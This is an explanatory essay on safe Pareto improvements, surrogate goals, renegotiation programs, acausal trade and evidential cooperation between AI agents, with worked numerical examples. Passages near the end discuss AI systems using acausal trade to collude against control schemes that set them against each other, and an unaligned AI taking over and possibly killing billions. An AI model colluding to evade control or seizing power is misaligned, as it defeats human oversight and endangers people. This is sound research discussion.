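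An ordinary deal can fail if both sides are optimistic about what they would get without one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that this can happen even when the parties can make binding joint commitments. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) avoids the problem by improving on each possible outcome separately, so the parties don't have to agree on how their bargaining would have ended or what division would be fair. An AI that favors the Nash bargaining solution and one that favors the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution could both accept the same SPI.

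### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) gave the first formal account in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, which considers players who each delegate a game to a representative. Let Π(G) be the outcome when the representatives play game G. A changed game S is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on G if every player is certain to do at least as well under Π(S) as under Π(G), judged by that player's original values. The SPI is strict if at least one player also has some chance of doing better.

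In the main example, two countries both want an empty desert that contains oil, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Having an army is better whatever the other side does, so both commissions would raise one. That leaves the following game, with A's payoff first.

| | B demands | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands** | −3 / −3 | 2 / 0 |
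| **A refrains** | 0 / 2 | 1 / 1 |

The countries can improve on this by forbidding their commissions to raise armies but telling them to treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −3 to each side. The commissions then face the same table as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both make demands, there is no war because neither side has an army, and each country actually gets 1. The other three outcomes are worth the same as before.

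Suppose each country is 90% sure that the other will refrain, so each expects 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 from demanding. A fixed deal would have to give each country at least 1.5, but no outcome is worth more than 2 in total, so both demand the desert and they go to war. With the new instructions, each expects 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 from demanding, and when both demand the desert they get 1 each.

The argument depends on two assumptions about the commissions. They must ignore any option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and they must play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that names can matter in practice, because people often settle on whichever option stands out. The first assumption can also fail if the commissions can make further commitments or will meet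 repeatedly.

The commissions must also base their decisions on the −3 rather than the true payoffs. If they used the true payoffs, both would always demand the desert and get 1, and a country that would otherwise have won 2 would be worse off.

Each country should give the new instructions only if the other does too, since a country that disarmed alone would lose 5. They can do this if their instructions can refer to each other. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any safe Pareto improvement can be a program equilibrium, as long as the original way of playing gives each player at least its minimax payoff.

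### Surrogate goals

Sometimes one side can bring about most of the improvement by itself, by adopting a surrogate goal. This is an added goal that matters little to the agent's original values and that others can threaten instead of the things the agent originally valued. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year.

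Suppose B threatens to destroy paperclips worth 40 units to A unless A hands over 10 units. Carrying out the threat would use up 5 of B's units, and A gives in to such threats 70% of the time. A then adopts a new goal of avoiding green glass cubes, and one large cube would bother it as much as losing 40 units. Building that cube would use up 4 of B's units. The table gives A's losses by its original values, under which cubes don't matter.

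| What B threatens | How often A gives in | B's expected gain | A's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The paperclips** | 70% | 5.5 | 19 |
| **A cube** | 70% | 5.8 | 7 |
| **A cube** | 60% | 4.4 | 6 |
| **A cube** | 80% | 7.2 | 8 |

If A gives in equally often to threats against the paperclips and threats to build a cube, B prefers to threaten to build the cube. A still hands over 10 units as often as before, but when it refuses, B builds a harmless cube and the paperclips survive. If A gives in to cube threats only 60% of the time, B does better by threatening the paperclips again. If A gives in to cube threats 80% of the time, threatening A becomes more profitable, so A can expect more threats.

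The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda on SPIs calls the required property "concession equivalence". A must be as likely to concede to a threat to build a cube as to an equally credible threat against the paperclips. It doesn't have to dislike cubes, and if it did, it might also waste resources on preventing them.

The cube has to be a slightly smaller loss for B than the original threat, or B has no reason to switch. This slightly strengthens B's position, so the improvement is only approximately safe. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models this with the Nash bargaining solution. If carrying out a fully credible threat would mean a loss of T for A and C for B, A pays (T − C)/2 to avoid it. With T at 40, lowering C from 5 to 4 raises the payment from 17.5 to 18 units.

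A must also know roughly how B sees the two threats. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies this kind of private information as a main obstacle. If destroying the paperclips would use up only 2 of B's units, B would expect 6.4 from that threat and would ignore the cube. A could choose a surrogate that used up so few units to threaten that any possible B would prefer it, but A would then be giving most threateners more than it needed to.

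Doubt causes a similar problem. Suppose B suspects that A is faking its dislike of cubes and would never give in to a cube threat. If B thinks the chance of this is above 21%, it will threaten the paperclips even if building the cube took no resources.

### Renegotiating after a clash

Surrogate goals are designed for threats, but many clashes are between two sides that each think their demand is reasonable. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, propose renegotiation programs for these cases. Each party starts with the program it would have used anyway, its default, and wraps it in a procedure:

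1. Check whether the other side's program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, follow the default.
2. If it does, work out what would happen if both sides followed their defaults.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, propose another that is at least as good for both sides.
4. If the two proposals match, carry them out. Otherwise, accept the default outcome.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two agents negotiating over the values of a successor AI. A demands a 50% share, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still fail to agree. But both propose fighting for control without the device, so they fight without it.

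Superintelligences could agree to simulate a fight and accept the result instead of fighting. Single combat between champions is a rough human precedent. A simulation would avoid arguments about the odds, but an accurate one would need information about each side's weapons, which neither may want to reveal.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that using renegotiation programs is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), and that under certain assumptions no party has a reason to refuse to use them. A renegotiation program behaves exactly as the default would unless the other side also renegotiates, in which case the outcome is at least as good as the default outcome. The main assumption is that nobody will punish a party for being willing to renegotiate.

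The proposals still have to match, which could restart the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses those values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each assistant might then propose its favourite slot again.

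In a second version of the program, each side announces a set of outcomes it would accept, and an agreed rule picks an efficient outcome that both sides accept. One assistant accepts the first slot and any outcome that is no better for either principal. The other does the same with the second slot. Both accept the third slot, so the meeting takes place then.

Accepting the third slot gives the other principal only 1, which they could have had by giving in completely, so it doesn't reward them for being stubborn. Each side can therefore offer this much without weakening its bargaining position.

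DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, on their assumptions, each party can secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, this is 1. They also show that no higher minimum holds in general. When two AIs divide 100 units, the efficient outcomes include giving everything to one side, so the guaranteed minimum is no units. The guarantee would rule out only outcomes that are worse for some party than getting no units, such as the doomsday device. Those may be the most important outcomes to prevent, but the AIs could still fight a war that destroyed most of what they were fighting over.

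The proof assumes that the parties choose their programs independently and can check exactly how the other side's program would have responded to a different program. Each must also be certain that offering its minimum won't make the other side bargain harder. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the choices needn't be independent, but says this needs more checking. It also thinks the second version needs revising, because the program makes its offer even to counterparts that have become more aggressive. Limiting the offer to counterparts that haven't seems to fix this, though nobody has confirmed it formally.

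### Promises that others can check afterwards

The Demand Game requires each country to know how the other's commission really makes its decisions, which may be impossible when the decision-maker is a human government or an opaque neural network. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study SPIs based on promises that others can check by watching what happens. One kind is a token game, in which the parties write moves on paper, reveal them at the same time, and then take the actions they agreed that combination of moves would stand for.

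One example is a dispute between two countries over a newly ice-free sea route. Each can claim the disputed part by announcement or by sending its navy. The whole route is worth more under one country's control, but a country that claimed the other's undisputed part on its own would provoke international outrage, so by default neither does. A token game lets them gain the extra value of putting the whole route under one country's control.

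| Moves written down | Payoffs without the token game | What the countries do instead | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both announce** | 2 / 2 | Share the disputed part with probability 20%; otherwise toss a coin for the whole route | 3.2 / 3.2 |
| **Only A sends its navy** | 5 / 0 | Give the whole route to A with probability 2/3 and to B with probability 1/3 | 5 / 2 |
| **Both send navies** | −10 / −10 | Toss a coin between sharing the disputed part and war | −4 / −4 |

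Every new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the strategic situation is unchanged and the countries should write down the moves they would have made. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the clash of navies, but their formula gives −4.) Because the countries now respond to their real payoffs, a clash has to remain bad enough to deter them. The token game therefore keeps a 50% chance of war, while the Demand Game's instructions remove it.

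Sauerberg and Oesterheld also give a fast method for deciding whether a token-game SPI exists when the moves can stand for lotteries. If the parties can only promise not to use certain moves, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. If all parties can credibly reveal what they would have done, an SPI exists whenever the original game could still end wastefully after they discard moves that are always worse than another. All of these promises need a penalty for breaking them, such as a court judgement or a loss of reputation, and two superintelligences might face neither.

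Token games also can't help with some simple disputes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that in a two-player game, token games offer no SPI that keeps the strategic situation the same if two or more of the possible default payoffs are already efficient, even if the parties can destroy some of their own resources. This applies to the commitment race where each AI either stays flexible or binds itself to demand 60 units. Splits of 60–40 and 40–60 waste nothing, so the token game would have to leave both unchanged, which forces it to leave the war unchanged too.

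Allowing the parties to pay each other makes SPIs much more common in randomly generated games, but it doesn't help in this race, because the efficient splits already add up to 100. Bringing in an outside party does help, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that this works in almost any game where the total payoff can vary. A and B could sell a third AI the right to take all 100 units if their demands clash. In the equilibrium of the race, a clash happens 4% of the time, so the right is worth 4 units. A and B get 2 each in advance, which raises what each expects from 48 to 50. They still lose all 100 units if they clash, but the units go to the third AI instead of being destroyed. One danger is that the third AI would have a reason to provoke a clash.

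### Would cheaper conflict lead to bigger demands?

People with insurance sometimes take more risks, and AIs that expect conflict to be mild might likewise make larger demands. Suppose A and B agree that a clash in the same race will leave each with 30 units instead of nothing. If each still binds itself with probability 1/5, each expects 49.2 units, up from 48. But binding is less risky when a clash does less harm, so the equilibrium probability rises to 1/2 and demands clash a quarter of the time. Each then expects only 45 units, 3 fewer than without the agreement.

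This doesn't contradict the definition of an SPI, which compares outcomes for a given set of original strategies. But an AI may choose those strategies knowing that the SPI will soften any conflict. Its rival should therefore refuse to take part unless it knows that taking part won't lead to larger demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests two ways to make this precise:

- **Participation independence** means that A makes the same demands as it would have made if B had not taken part.
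- **Foreknowledge independence** means that A makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known from the start that B would not take part.

Suppose A demands 60 units whether or not B takes part, but would have demanded 50 if it had known that B would refuse. A satisfies the first condition but not the second. If B does refuse, a real war is more likely than if A had never heard of SPIs. Under the first condition, B knows that taking part won't weaken its position. It is less clear whether the second condition is necessary, and the Center describes both definitions as provisional.

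Either condition would be hard to verify, because it concerns what A would have done in different circumstances. For example, A might have chosen a more aggressive representative years earlier because it expected conflict to be mild. Adopting a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining decisions could help. An AI that already dislikes glass cubes has something to lose from a cube threat, so it has no reason to bargain more recklessly. Its rival would then only need to verify the change of goal. But a rival might bargain harder against an AI simply because it uses SPIs, which would violate the assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation.

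### Which improvement, and better than what?

Parties may also disagree about which SPI to use. In the Demand Game, they could replace war, which gives each country −3, with a payoff of 1 each, with 2 for A and 0 for B, or with 0 for A and 2 for B. All three are better for both countries than war, but each could hold out for the one that favours it. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. Announcing sets of acceptable outcomes partly solves it, since the parties can fall back on the least that each would get from an efficient deal. They may still miss a better outcome by arguing over it.

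Oesterheld points out another difficulty, which he calls a gap in the justification for SPIs. An SPI is better than the default it modifies, but it may not be better than every other policy. Suppose A expects to get 1 in the Demand Game by delegating to its commission, and the SPI might raise this to 1.2. If A could publicly bind itself to demand the desert, and B would then back down, A would get 2. The SPI's advantage over ordinary delegation gives A no reason to prefer it to this threat.

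One reply is that B may not back down. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that people often resist obvious coercion out of a sense of fairness or to protect their reputation, and would have neither reason to resist an SPI. A more general solution is to find an SPI that improves on any policy A might consider. Renegotiation programs are an attempt at this, because A could use "always demand the desert" as its default and still agree to replace a war with something less destructive. Whether A would want to do so depends on what is assumed about B's response. A third approach is to adopt a surrogate goal first and only then decide whether to make other commitments.

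### Early choices that rule the method out

An AI could lose the chance to use a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) before it understands the idea. If it has irrevocably committed to fight whenever a rival refuses its demand, it can no longer replace the fight with a lottery. Commitment races make this more likely. Surrogate goals may also work only if an AI adopts them before making any demands. If so, rivals may no longer have a reason to accept a surrogate goal from an AI that learns of the idea later.

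Sensible precautions could have the same effect. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal for any later conflict. The Center expects that advanced AIs will probably use SPIs without special encouragement, but it isn't certain enough of this to rely on it.

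## Acausal trade: exchange by mutual prediction

Surrogate goals and renegotiation only work if the parties can learn something about each other. Acausal trade is a proposed way for agents with no causal contact to cooperate. Each agent does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will reciprocate.

The idea of acausal trade grew out of attempts to justify cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In *Good and Real* (2006), the AI researcher Gary Drescher argued that an agent can have a reason to cooperate with another that thinks as it does, even if neither agent's choice affects the other's. In 2009, Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on LessWrong, and contributors there then asked whether agents with different goals and designs could cooperate in the same way. The EA Forum's *Acausal trade* entry calls this a speculative form of cooperation and refers readers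 to a 2012 LessWrong wiki article by Joshua Fox and others.

### A trade worked through

Suppose two AIs, A and B, are in regions so far apart that neither can ever affect the other. A values paperclips wherever they exist, and B values thumbtacks in the same way. In A's region, a unit of resources makes either one paperclip or two thumbtacks. In B's region, it makes either one thumbtack or two paperclips. If each AI spends 10 units on the other's goal, each gives up 10 of the objects it values in its own region and gains 20 in the other's.

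A might reason as follows:

1. Given what A knows about physics and how AIs arise, an AI like B probably exists.
2. B would make paperclips for A if it predicted that A was making thumbtacks for B, and otherwise would not.
3. B works out A's decision much as A works out B's, so B's prediction will probably match what A does.
4. A should therefore make the thumbtacks.

A will never learn whether this was right, so it has to decide based on probabilities. Suppose A is 90% sure that B exists, 90% sure that B would trade if it did, and 90% sure that B would predict A correctly. If A makes thumbtacks, there is a 73% chance that B makes paperclips. If A doesn't, B makes them only if it mispredicts A, and the chance of that is 8%. The difference of 65 percentage points is worth about 13 paperclips to A, which is more than the 10 it gives up. If A were only 80% sure of each of the three, the difference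 would be worth fewer than 8 paperclips, and A should keep its resources.

The trade has five requirements:

- A needs a reason to think that B exists.
- A must know what B values.
- B's prediction must track what A really does. If B would make the paperclips anyway, A gains nothing by paying for them.
- Both AIs need a decision theory that treats this link as a reason to act.
- They must arrive separately at the same terms, such as 10 units each.

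Critch describes a simple case that meets the third requirement. Two FairBots, programs that cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will, run on computers in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment. Neither affects the other, yet one can't print "defect" while the other prints "cooperate", because that outcome would be a logical contradiction. However, FairBots have each other's code, whereas A would have to work out B's code from first principles.

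### Three things that resemble it

*Who's afraid of acausal trades* argues that acausal trades are ordinary trades made with unusually weak information. In its example, a student of history learns of a civilisation that gave money to charity when people left apples in certain places. The student concludes that its descendants probably still do this, and leaves an apple. A commenter pointed out that the descendants would still look for the apple, so the apple would cause the donation. Acausal trade has no such causal link, because neither party observes what the other does.

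Evidential cooperation in large worlds, which Treutlein models, also requires no contact between agents. An agent cooperates because its choice is evidence of what similar agents choose, and unlike in acausal trade, it does not predict any particular partner.

Simulation can reintroduce causation into acausal trade. If B simulates A and then rewards the simulated A for making thumbtacks, the simulated A's conduct causes the reward. An AI that can't tell whether it is in such a simulation has an ordinary causal reason to do what the simulator would reward, so it might do so even if it follows causal decision theory.

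### Too many possible partners

A can imagine an AI that would reward it for making thumbtacks, but it can just as easily imagine one that would reward it for making none. Critics compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The argument leaves out other possible gods, who might reward something else. Suppose A thinks 60% of its possible partners would reward it for making thumbtacks and 40% would reward it equally for making none. Two-thirds of the expected benefit of making thumbtacks then cancels out.

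A could also divide its effort among many goals instead of betting on a single partner, according to how many agents probably hold each goal and how easily A can serve it. Armstrong's series of posts *Acausal trade* (2017) analyses which goals would do well in such a market. Trade is easiest between goals that barely compete. If one agent likes staples and another likes green objects, both can make green staples. Simple and popular goals also do well, because distant agents are more likely to think of them and more agents can offer something in return.

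Other goals are hard for a distant partner to advance. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants the largest possible network in which every node knows the name of every other node. A second network in another universe would be useless to it, because its nodes couldn't know the names of nodes in the first. An agent that cares about the average quality of paperclips may be worse off if strangers make more of them. An agent that wants many different people to flourish gains less if partners who can't coordinate create the same people twice.

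Armstrong's analysis suggests that A could narrow the list of partners considerably, but it doesn't show that enough would remain. A smaller trading network also gives each member less reason to contribute, so a modest shortage of partners can reduce trade disproportionately.

### Predicting a stranger

Distant agents know nothing specific about any one agent. At best they know statistically which kinds of agent tend to arise. Armstrong concludes that unusual agents would gain little from acausal trade and so have little reason to take part. Suppose humans who all share the same values pick one person to decide how to use all their resources, and by coincidence that person reasons unlike all the others. Distant agents will have based their treatment of humanity on how humans usually reason, so the person can keep everything without changing what humanity receives. Humanity couldn't do this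 deliberately, because a plan would make the choice of such a person predictable. If every agent is unusual enough, there may be no acausal trade at all.

*Acausal trade confuses me. Is the following right?* includes the objection that acausal trade faces a dilemma. Two agents that can't verify each other's conduct seem to have no grounds for thinking they are similar enough to cooperate, but if they can verify it, calling the trade acausal is misleading. The FairBots are a third possibility, since each proves what the other will do, but this works only for agents that know each other's reasoning very well.

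Getting that knowledge could take enormous computation. In the discussion of *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, a sceptic notes that no civilisation could simulate all the others, so each would have to simulate a sample and trade based on averages. A civilisation could then contribute nothing and still benefit from strangers who had never simulated it, and if enough did so, trade would collapse.

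If every civilisation simulates a million others, each is also simulated a million times on average. Each could reward only those simulated civilisations that reward the ones they simulate in turn. This might be stable, but checking it would require simulating the other civilisations' simulations too, which multiplies the computation. Proofs might take less computation, as they do for programs that read each other's code.

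### Terms and threats

Suppose A thinks that each side should spend 10 units, while B thinks that A should spend 20 for every 10 of B's. They can't haggle, and if each predicts that the other will insist, neither spends anything. Armstrong expects agents that accept a wide range of terms as fair to join the largest networks, though they would gain less from each partner. Several networks with different terms might also exist, and an agent could belong to more than one.

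B might make a threat instead of an offer. Armstrong says that a goal has a "negative side" if someone with no causal contact can make things worse by its standards. A simple paperclip maximiser is hard to threaten this way, because B can't reduce the number of paperclips in its own region if it was never going to make any. But an agent that hates suffering wherever it occurs could lose a great deal, because B could create suffering and stop only if it predicted that the agent would do what B wanted.

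Some goals are directly opposed, such as wanting more green in the universe and wanting less. In such cases, each side may have nothing to offer the other except not pursuing its own goal.

Refusing to pay removes the incentive for threats if the threatener predicts the refusal. The best-known story about acausal extortion, Roko's basilisk, fails partly for this reason. It appeared on LessWrong in 2010 and describes a future AI that punishes people who foresaw it but didn't help build it. People can't model such an AI in enough detail for its later behaviour to influence them, so it would gain nothing by punishing them. Superintelligences could model each other much better, which makes both trade and extortion more feasible. They could also end up in a commitment race.

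### Agents that would refuse to trade

A CDT agent won't make thumbtacks for B, and *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) adds that others would be foolish to cooperate with one, since it would not cooperate in return. So an AI with a suitable decision theory also needs partners that have one.

A CDT agent has a reason to change how it decides if others will predict its behaviour after learning of the change, and some people expect such agents to turn themselves into acausal traders. Armstrong notes, however, that this reason doesn't extend to predictions that others have already made. It doesn't extend to B either, since nothing A does to itself can influence what B predicts. DiGiovanni similarly argues that selection may favour agents that keep promises others can see, but may work against agents that give up resources for deals that bring them no material benefit. In the example, A ends up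 with 10 fewer units to use at home, while a neighbour that never trades keeps all of its own.

An extreme version of acausal trade would also include agents that don't exist. On this view, A should honour the deal that all possible agents would have made beforehand, because A might have come into being with different goals. Under that deal, they would all pursue the same mixture of goals. Armstrong compares this to buying insurance against never existing. But A couldn't have agreed to the deal before it existed, and it gains nothing from the insurance now that it does. The argument changes if many real agents enforce the deal, or if A might be in a simulation that someone is running to see whether A would agree.

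Designers might also build an AI that has no interest in acausal trade. Armstrong's *Acausal trade barriers* notes that some proposals for controlling AIs rely on setting them against each other, and that acausal trade could let them cooperate instead. Armstrong's remedy is to let a random event decide whether to switch the AI on, and to reward it only for results that depend on that event. The AI's trading partner can't observe the event, so it would make the same number of paperclips for the AI either way, and the AI would get no reward for them. The remedy fails if the AI thinks it may be in a simulation, because whoever runs the simulation can see whether the AI is on.

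### Shared norms instead of separate deals

Critch thinks the usual stories about acausal trade focus too much on deals between two parties, and that a civilisation would do better to ask what the whole population of distant civilisations would value and act on that. A civilisation could also help decide which norms that population follows, for instance by refusing certain kinds of trade. Critch calls the result "acausal normalcy" and sees moral philosophy as an early, very rough attempt to find such norms.

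Agents can follow norms of this kind without running endless simulations within simulations. Suppose each member of a group will follow a norm if it can prove that everyone would follow it if there were a proof that everyone does. Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem, shows in six lines that everyone in the group then follows the norm.

Critch's main candidate for such a norm is respect for boundaries, which means not crossing one without the consent of whoever is on the other side. Boundaries include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. On a cosmic scale, the norm would require aliens to get humanity's consent before visiting Earth. Critch also expects the norms to let species continue to exist, because most existing species want to.

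The argument is weakest in its choice of norm. Payor's lemma works equally well for any norm that the group is disposed to follow in this way, including a cruel one, so it doesn't show why the group would adopt a norm of respecting boundaries. The case for that norm rests on how important boundaries are to living things on Earth. Critics also point out that a civilisation can reason like this only about others whose decisions are linked to its own, and that very powerful civilisations may have little need of anyone's approval. Critch doesn't expect AIs to discover and obey these norms automatically, and says the idea doesn't solve AI safety.

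### Could such trades protect humans?

If an AI that doesn't share human values takes over the world, humans will have little to offer it. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such an AI would have no practical reason to keep its word, because humans couldn't punish it. But humans in another possible world, where AI turned out better for them, might have something to offer it. Rolf Nelson proposed an early version of such a trade on a mailing list in 2007. Bostrom later wrote a draft paper that the Future of Humanity Institute described as a possible "Hail Mary" for AI safety, a way that acausal trade might improve the odds if nobody had solved the control problem in time.

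Matolcsi (2024) describes one such trade in detail in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. If humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its values and settles much of the universe, it should simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. When a simulated AI takes over, the simulators watch what it does. They give it 10 real planets if it spares the humans and binds itself never to harm them, and at best a server to run on if it doesn't.

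An AI that has just taken over can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. By sparing humanity, it would gain 10 planets if it is in a simulation and lose one planet if it isn't. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible should therefore spare humanity if it thinks the chance of being in such a simulation is above 1 in 11. Matolcsi regards this as essentially a trade between worlds where humans succeed and worlds where they fail.

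For an AI that maximises its expected paperclips, the value of the trade depends on the total resources that humans give it across the worlds where they keep control. Running more simulations doesn't by itself make the trade better. Let p be the share of worlds in which humans keep control, f the fraction of their resources that they give, and c the fraction of its resources that an AI would lose by sparing humanity. The trade is worthwhile for the AI if p × f is greater than (1 − p) × c.

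c could be larger than one planet's share, because leaving Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose at most a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe, and thinks enough people would contribute to give a ten-millionth. With those figures, p has to exceed 1 in 11. If the successful worlds gave 1% of their resources, a p of about one in a million would be enough.

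Nate Soares, who helped develop functional decision theory, doubts that p is anywhere near that high. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events split the world into branches. A 50% chance that humans succeed may mean only that nobody knows whether they succeed in nearly all of the branches or in almost none, rather than that they succeed in half. If a doomed world was 75 lucky coin tosses away from success, the successful branches would have about one part in 4 × 10²² of the total weight. Soares estimates that they would struggle to buy even one star for the humans in the failed branches.

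Matolcsi replied that the branches could have split much earlier. Quantum events decades ago affected which people were born, and one person's work on AI safety might change the odds of success by far more than one part in 10²². Soares then agreed that 75 coin tosses would very likely be enough to save a doomed world if they had happened 50 years ago, but still guessed, tentatively, that 75 tosses starting today would not be.

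This makes the claim that the survivors could offer almost nothing much less convincing. Soares has a better objection, which is that doomed populations would compete for the survivors' help. The earlier the branches split, the more such populations the survivors would have to choose from, and the less reason they would have to favour this one. Other AIs might also outbid the survivors, for example by offering two planets of paperclips for one planet of staples. Matolcsi answers that some humans would give up far more than one planet to save Earth, while an AI that values every planet equally would not. It also matters little that AIs might want many different things, as long as the survivors compensate each kind of AI in proportion to how often it takes over.

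The survivors might also not want to make this trade, since they would be giving up 10 habitable planets to save one. Matolcsi admits that this is a bad deal for anyone who only wants as much happiness as possible, but has promised to contribute anyway. One commenter compared such promises to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi thinks an adult might well keep that vow if it required only a hundred-millionth of the fortune.

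Soares accepts that someone might trade for human survival, but thinks a coalition of kind aliens is more likely to do so than humanity's surviving relatives. On this view, humans would owe their rescue to the charity of strangers, having done little to earn it. More simply, the AI might store scans of human brains and sell them to aliens it met later, which would be ordinary trade.

Matolcsi thinks the argument is a strong reason not to put the chance that AI kills literally everyone above 80%. But it assumes that the AI takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation, and that other possible simulators don't want something else. Even if the argument holds, people would have little protection during the takeover. An AI in a hurry to defeat its rivals might kill billions of people if that improved its chances, because a few planets would be worth much less to it than control of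 the universe.

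## Evidential cooperation in large worlds: the argument and its premises

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) requires an agent only to treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents with different values will choose. This is a weaker requirement than that of acausal trade, in which each agent must predict a partner it can never observe.

### Superrationality

ECL builds on an argument that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published in *Scientific American* in 1983. Hofstadter thought rational players of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma should cooperate if each knows the others are rational too. He called this superrationality, which means choosing on the assumption that others who reason as you do will make the same choice.

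*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts Hofstadter's example into a donation game. Twenty people who can't communicate each receive a letter asking them to reply C or D. A player who replies C gives each of the other 19 players $2, and a player who replies D gets $5. Each cares only about their own money, and replying D earns them $5 more than replying C whatever the others do. But each player gets $38 if everyone replies C and only $5 if everyone replies D.

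The letter adds that the players think alike about strange problems like this one, so a player who replies C has reason to expect more C's from the others. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), replying C is better if it raises the probability that each of the others replies C by more than 5/38, about 13 percentage points.

Hofstadter denied that this involved any mysterious influence. Schoolchildren work out the answer to 507 divided by 13 rather than choosing it, and a child who does so correctly can expect others who also do so correctly to get the same answer.

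Oesterheld prefers to base the argument on similarity between the players, because outside a thought experiment they have no guarantee that everyone is rational. He also thinks superrationality matters little between people on Earth, who usually have much better evidence about each other than their own choices provide.

### The argument

Distant agents can't get that better evidence about each other. Suppose A cares only about reducing suffering and has already removed nearly all of it from its region. A could remove a little more, worth 1 unit to A, or create a happy society full of art and science, worth 100 units to distant agents who value such things. Elsewhere, an agent that values art has run out of easy ways to make its own region more interesting, but could relieve a great deal of suffering there at little loss to itself. If the two reason alike, A's generosity is evidence that the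 other agent will be generous.

The general argument has six premises:

1. The universe contains many agents who make decisions much as A does.
2. A's choice is evidence about their choices.
3. A should take this evidence into account when it chooses.
4. Many of these agents have different values from A's and care about what happens in A's region.
5. They would all do better if each gave some weight to the others' values.
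6. A can estimate what the others want.

If all six are true, A should help distant agents whenever they would gain much more than A would lose.

An agent needn't help the same agents that help it. Suppose A can benefit only B, B only C, and C only A. If all three reason alike, A's decision to help B is evidence that C will help A. A could do nothing without being caught, but that would be evidence that C will do nothing too.

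### Are there enough similar agents?

Oesterheld's argument works with any physical theory on which there are enough agents, such as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics or a theory on which space is infinite. If space is infinite and similar, on average, everywhere, then there are infinitely many civilisations, even if they are extremely rare.

ECL needs the universe to be very large, but not infinite. Measurements can't prove that space is infinite, because no instrument is precise enough to rule out a very slight positive curvature, which would make it finite. If A thinks there is a reasonable chance that the universe is large enough, it can act as though it were, because most of the agents its choice could be evidence about exist in that case. This is probably the easiest of the six premises to accept.

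### How much does one choice reveal about others?

The evidence is strongest between exact copies. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past*, imagines a person whose perfect copy is in an identical room far away. If the person wants certain words to appear on the copy's whiteboard, they can write those words on their own whiteboard, because the copy will write the same thing.

Small differences needn't matter. Two players in the donation game will almost certainly make the same choice even if one receives the letter in Times New Roman and the other in Arial. Greater differences weaken the evidence that one agent's choice provides about another's, but large numbers of agents can make up for this. In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Nguyen and Aldred (2024) repeat Oesterheld's analogy that if each of a million balls has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being blue, many are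 almost certainly blue. Likewise, if A's choice has a small chance of matching each distant agent's for the right reason, and these chances are fairly independent, it almost certainly matches many of theirs.

Knowing too much about what others will do can remove the evidence that one's own choice provides about theirs. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a player in the donation game writes C on a postcard and takes it to the post office, where a worker who predicts these games almost perfectly reveals that 18 of the other 19 players will choose D. The player's own choice now provides almost no evidence about theirs, so the player switches to D. The others have all heard similar predictions and do the same, so nearly everyone ends up worse off because of information that seemed useful to each of them.

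One remedy is to commit to C before hearing the prediction. Being updateless, which Oesterheld favours, has the same effect.

**When agents resemble their own kind more**

Another problem is that A's choice may be evidence only about agents who share A's values. If A helps others, those agents will probably do the same, and so spend less on what A wants. A gains only if its choice is also evidence that agents with different values will cooperate.

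Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are a million agents with A's values and a million with other values. Each agent that cooperates gives up 1 unit for its own values and provides 3 units for the other side's. A's correlation with another agent is how much A's cooperation raises the probability that the other agent cooperates. For agents who share A's values, this correlation is 0.5.

| Correlation with agents of other values | Units A's side gives up | Units A's side receives | Net change |
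|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 500,000 | 1,500,000 | +1,000,000 |
| **0.2** | 500,000 | 600,000 | +100,000 |
| **0.1** | 500,000 | 300,000 | −200,000 |

Cooperation is worthwhile only if the correlation with agents that have other values is above 0.5/3, or about 0.17. A's own unit barely changes the total.

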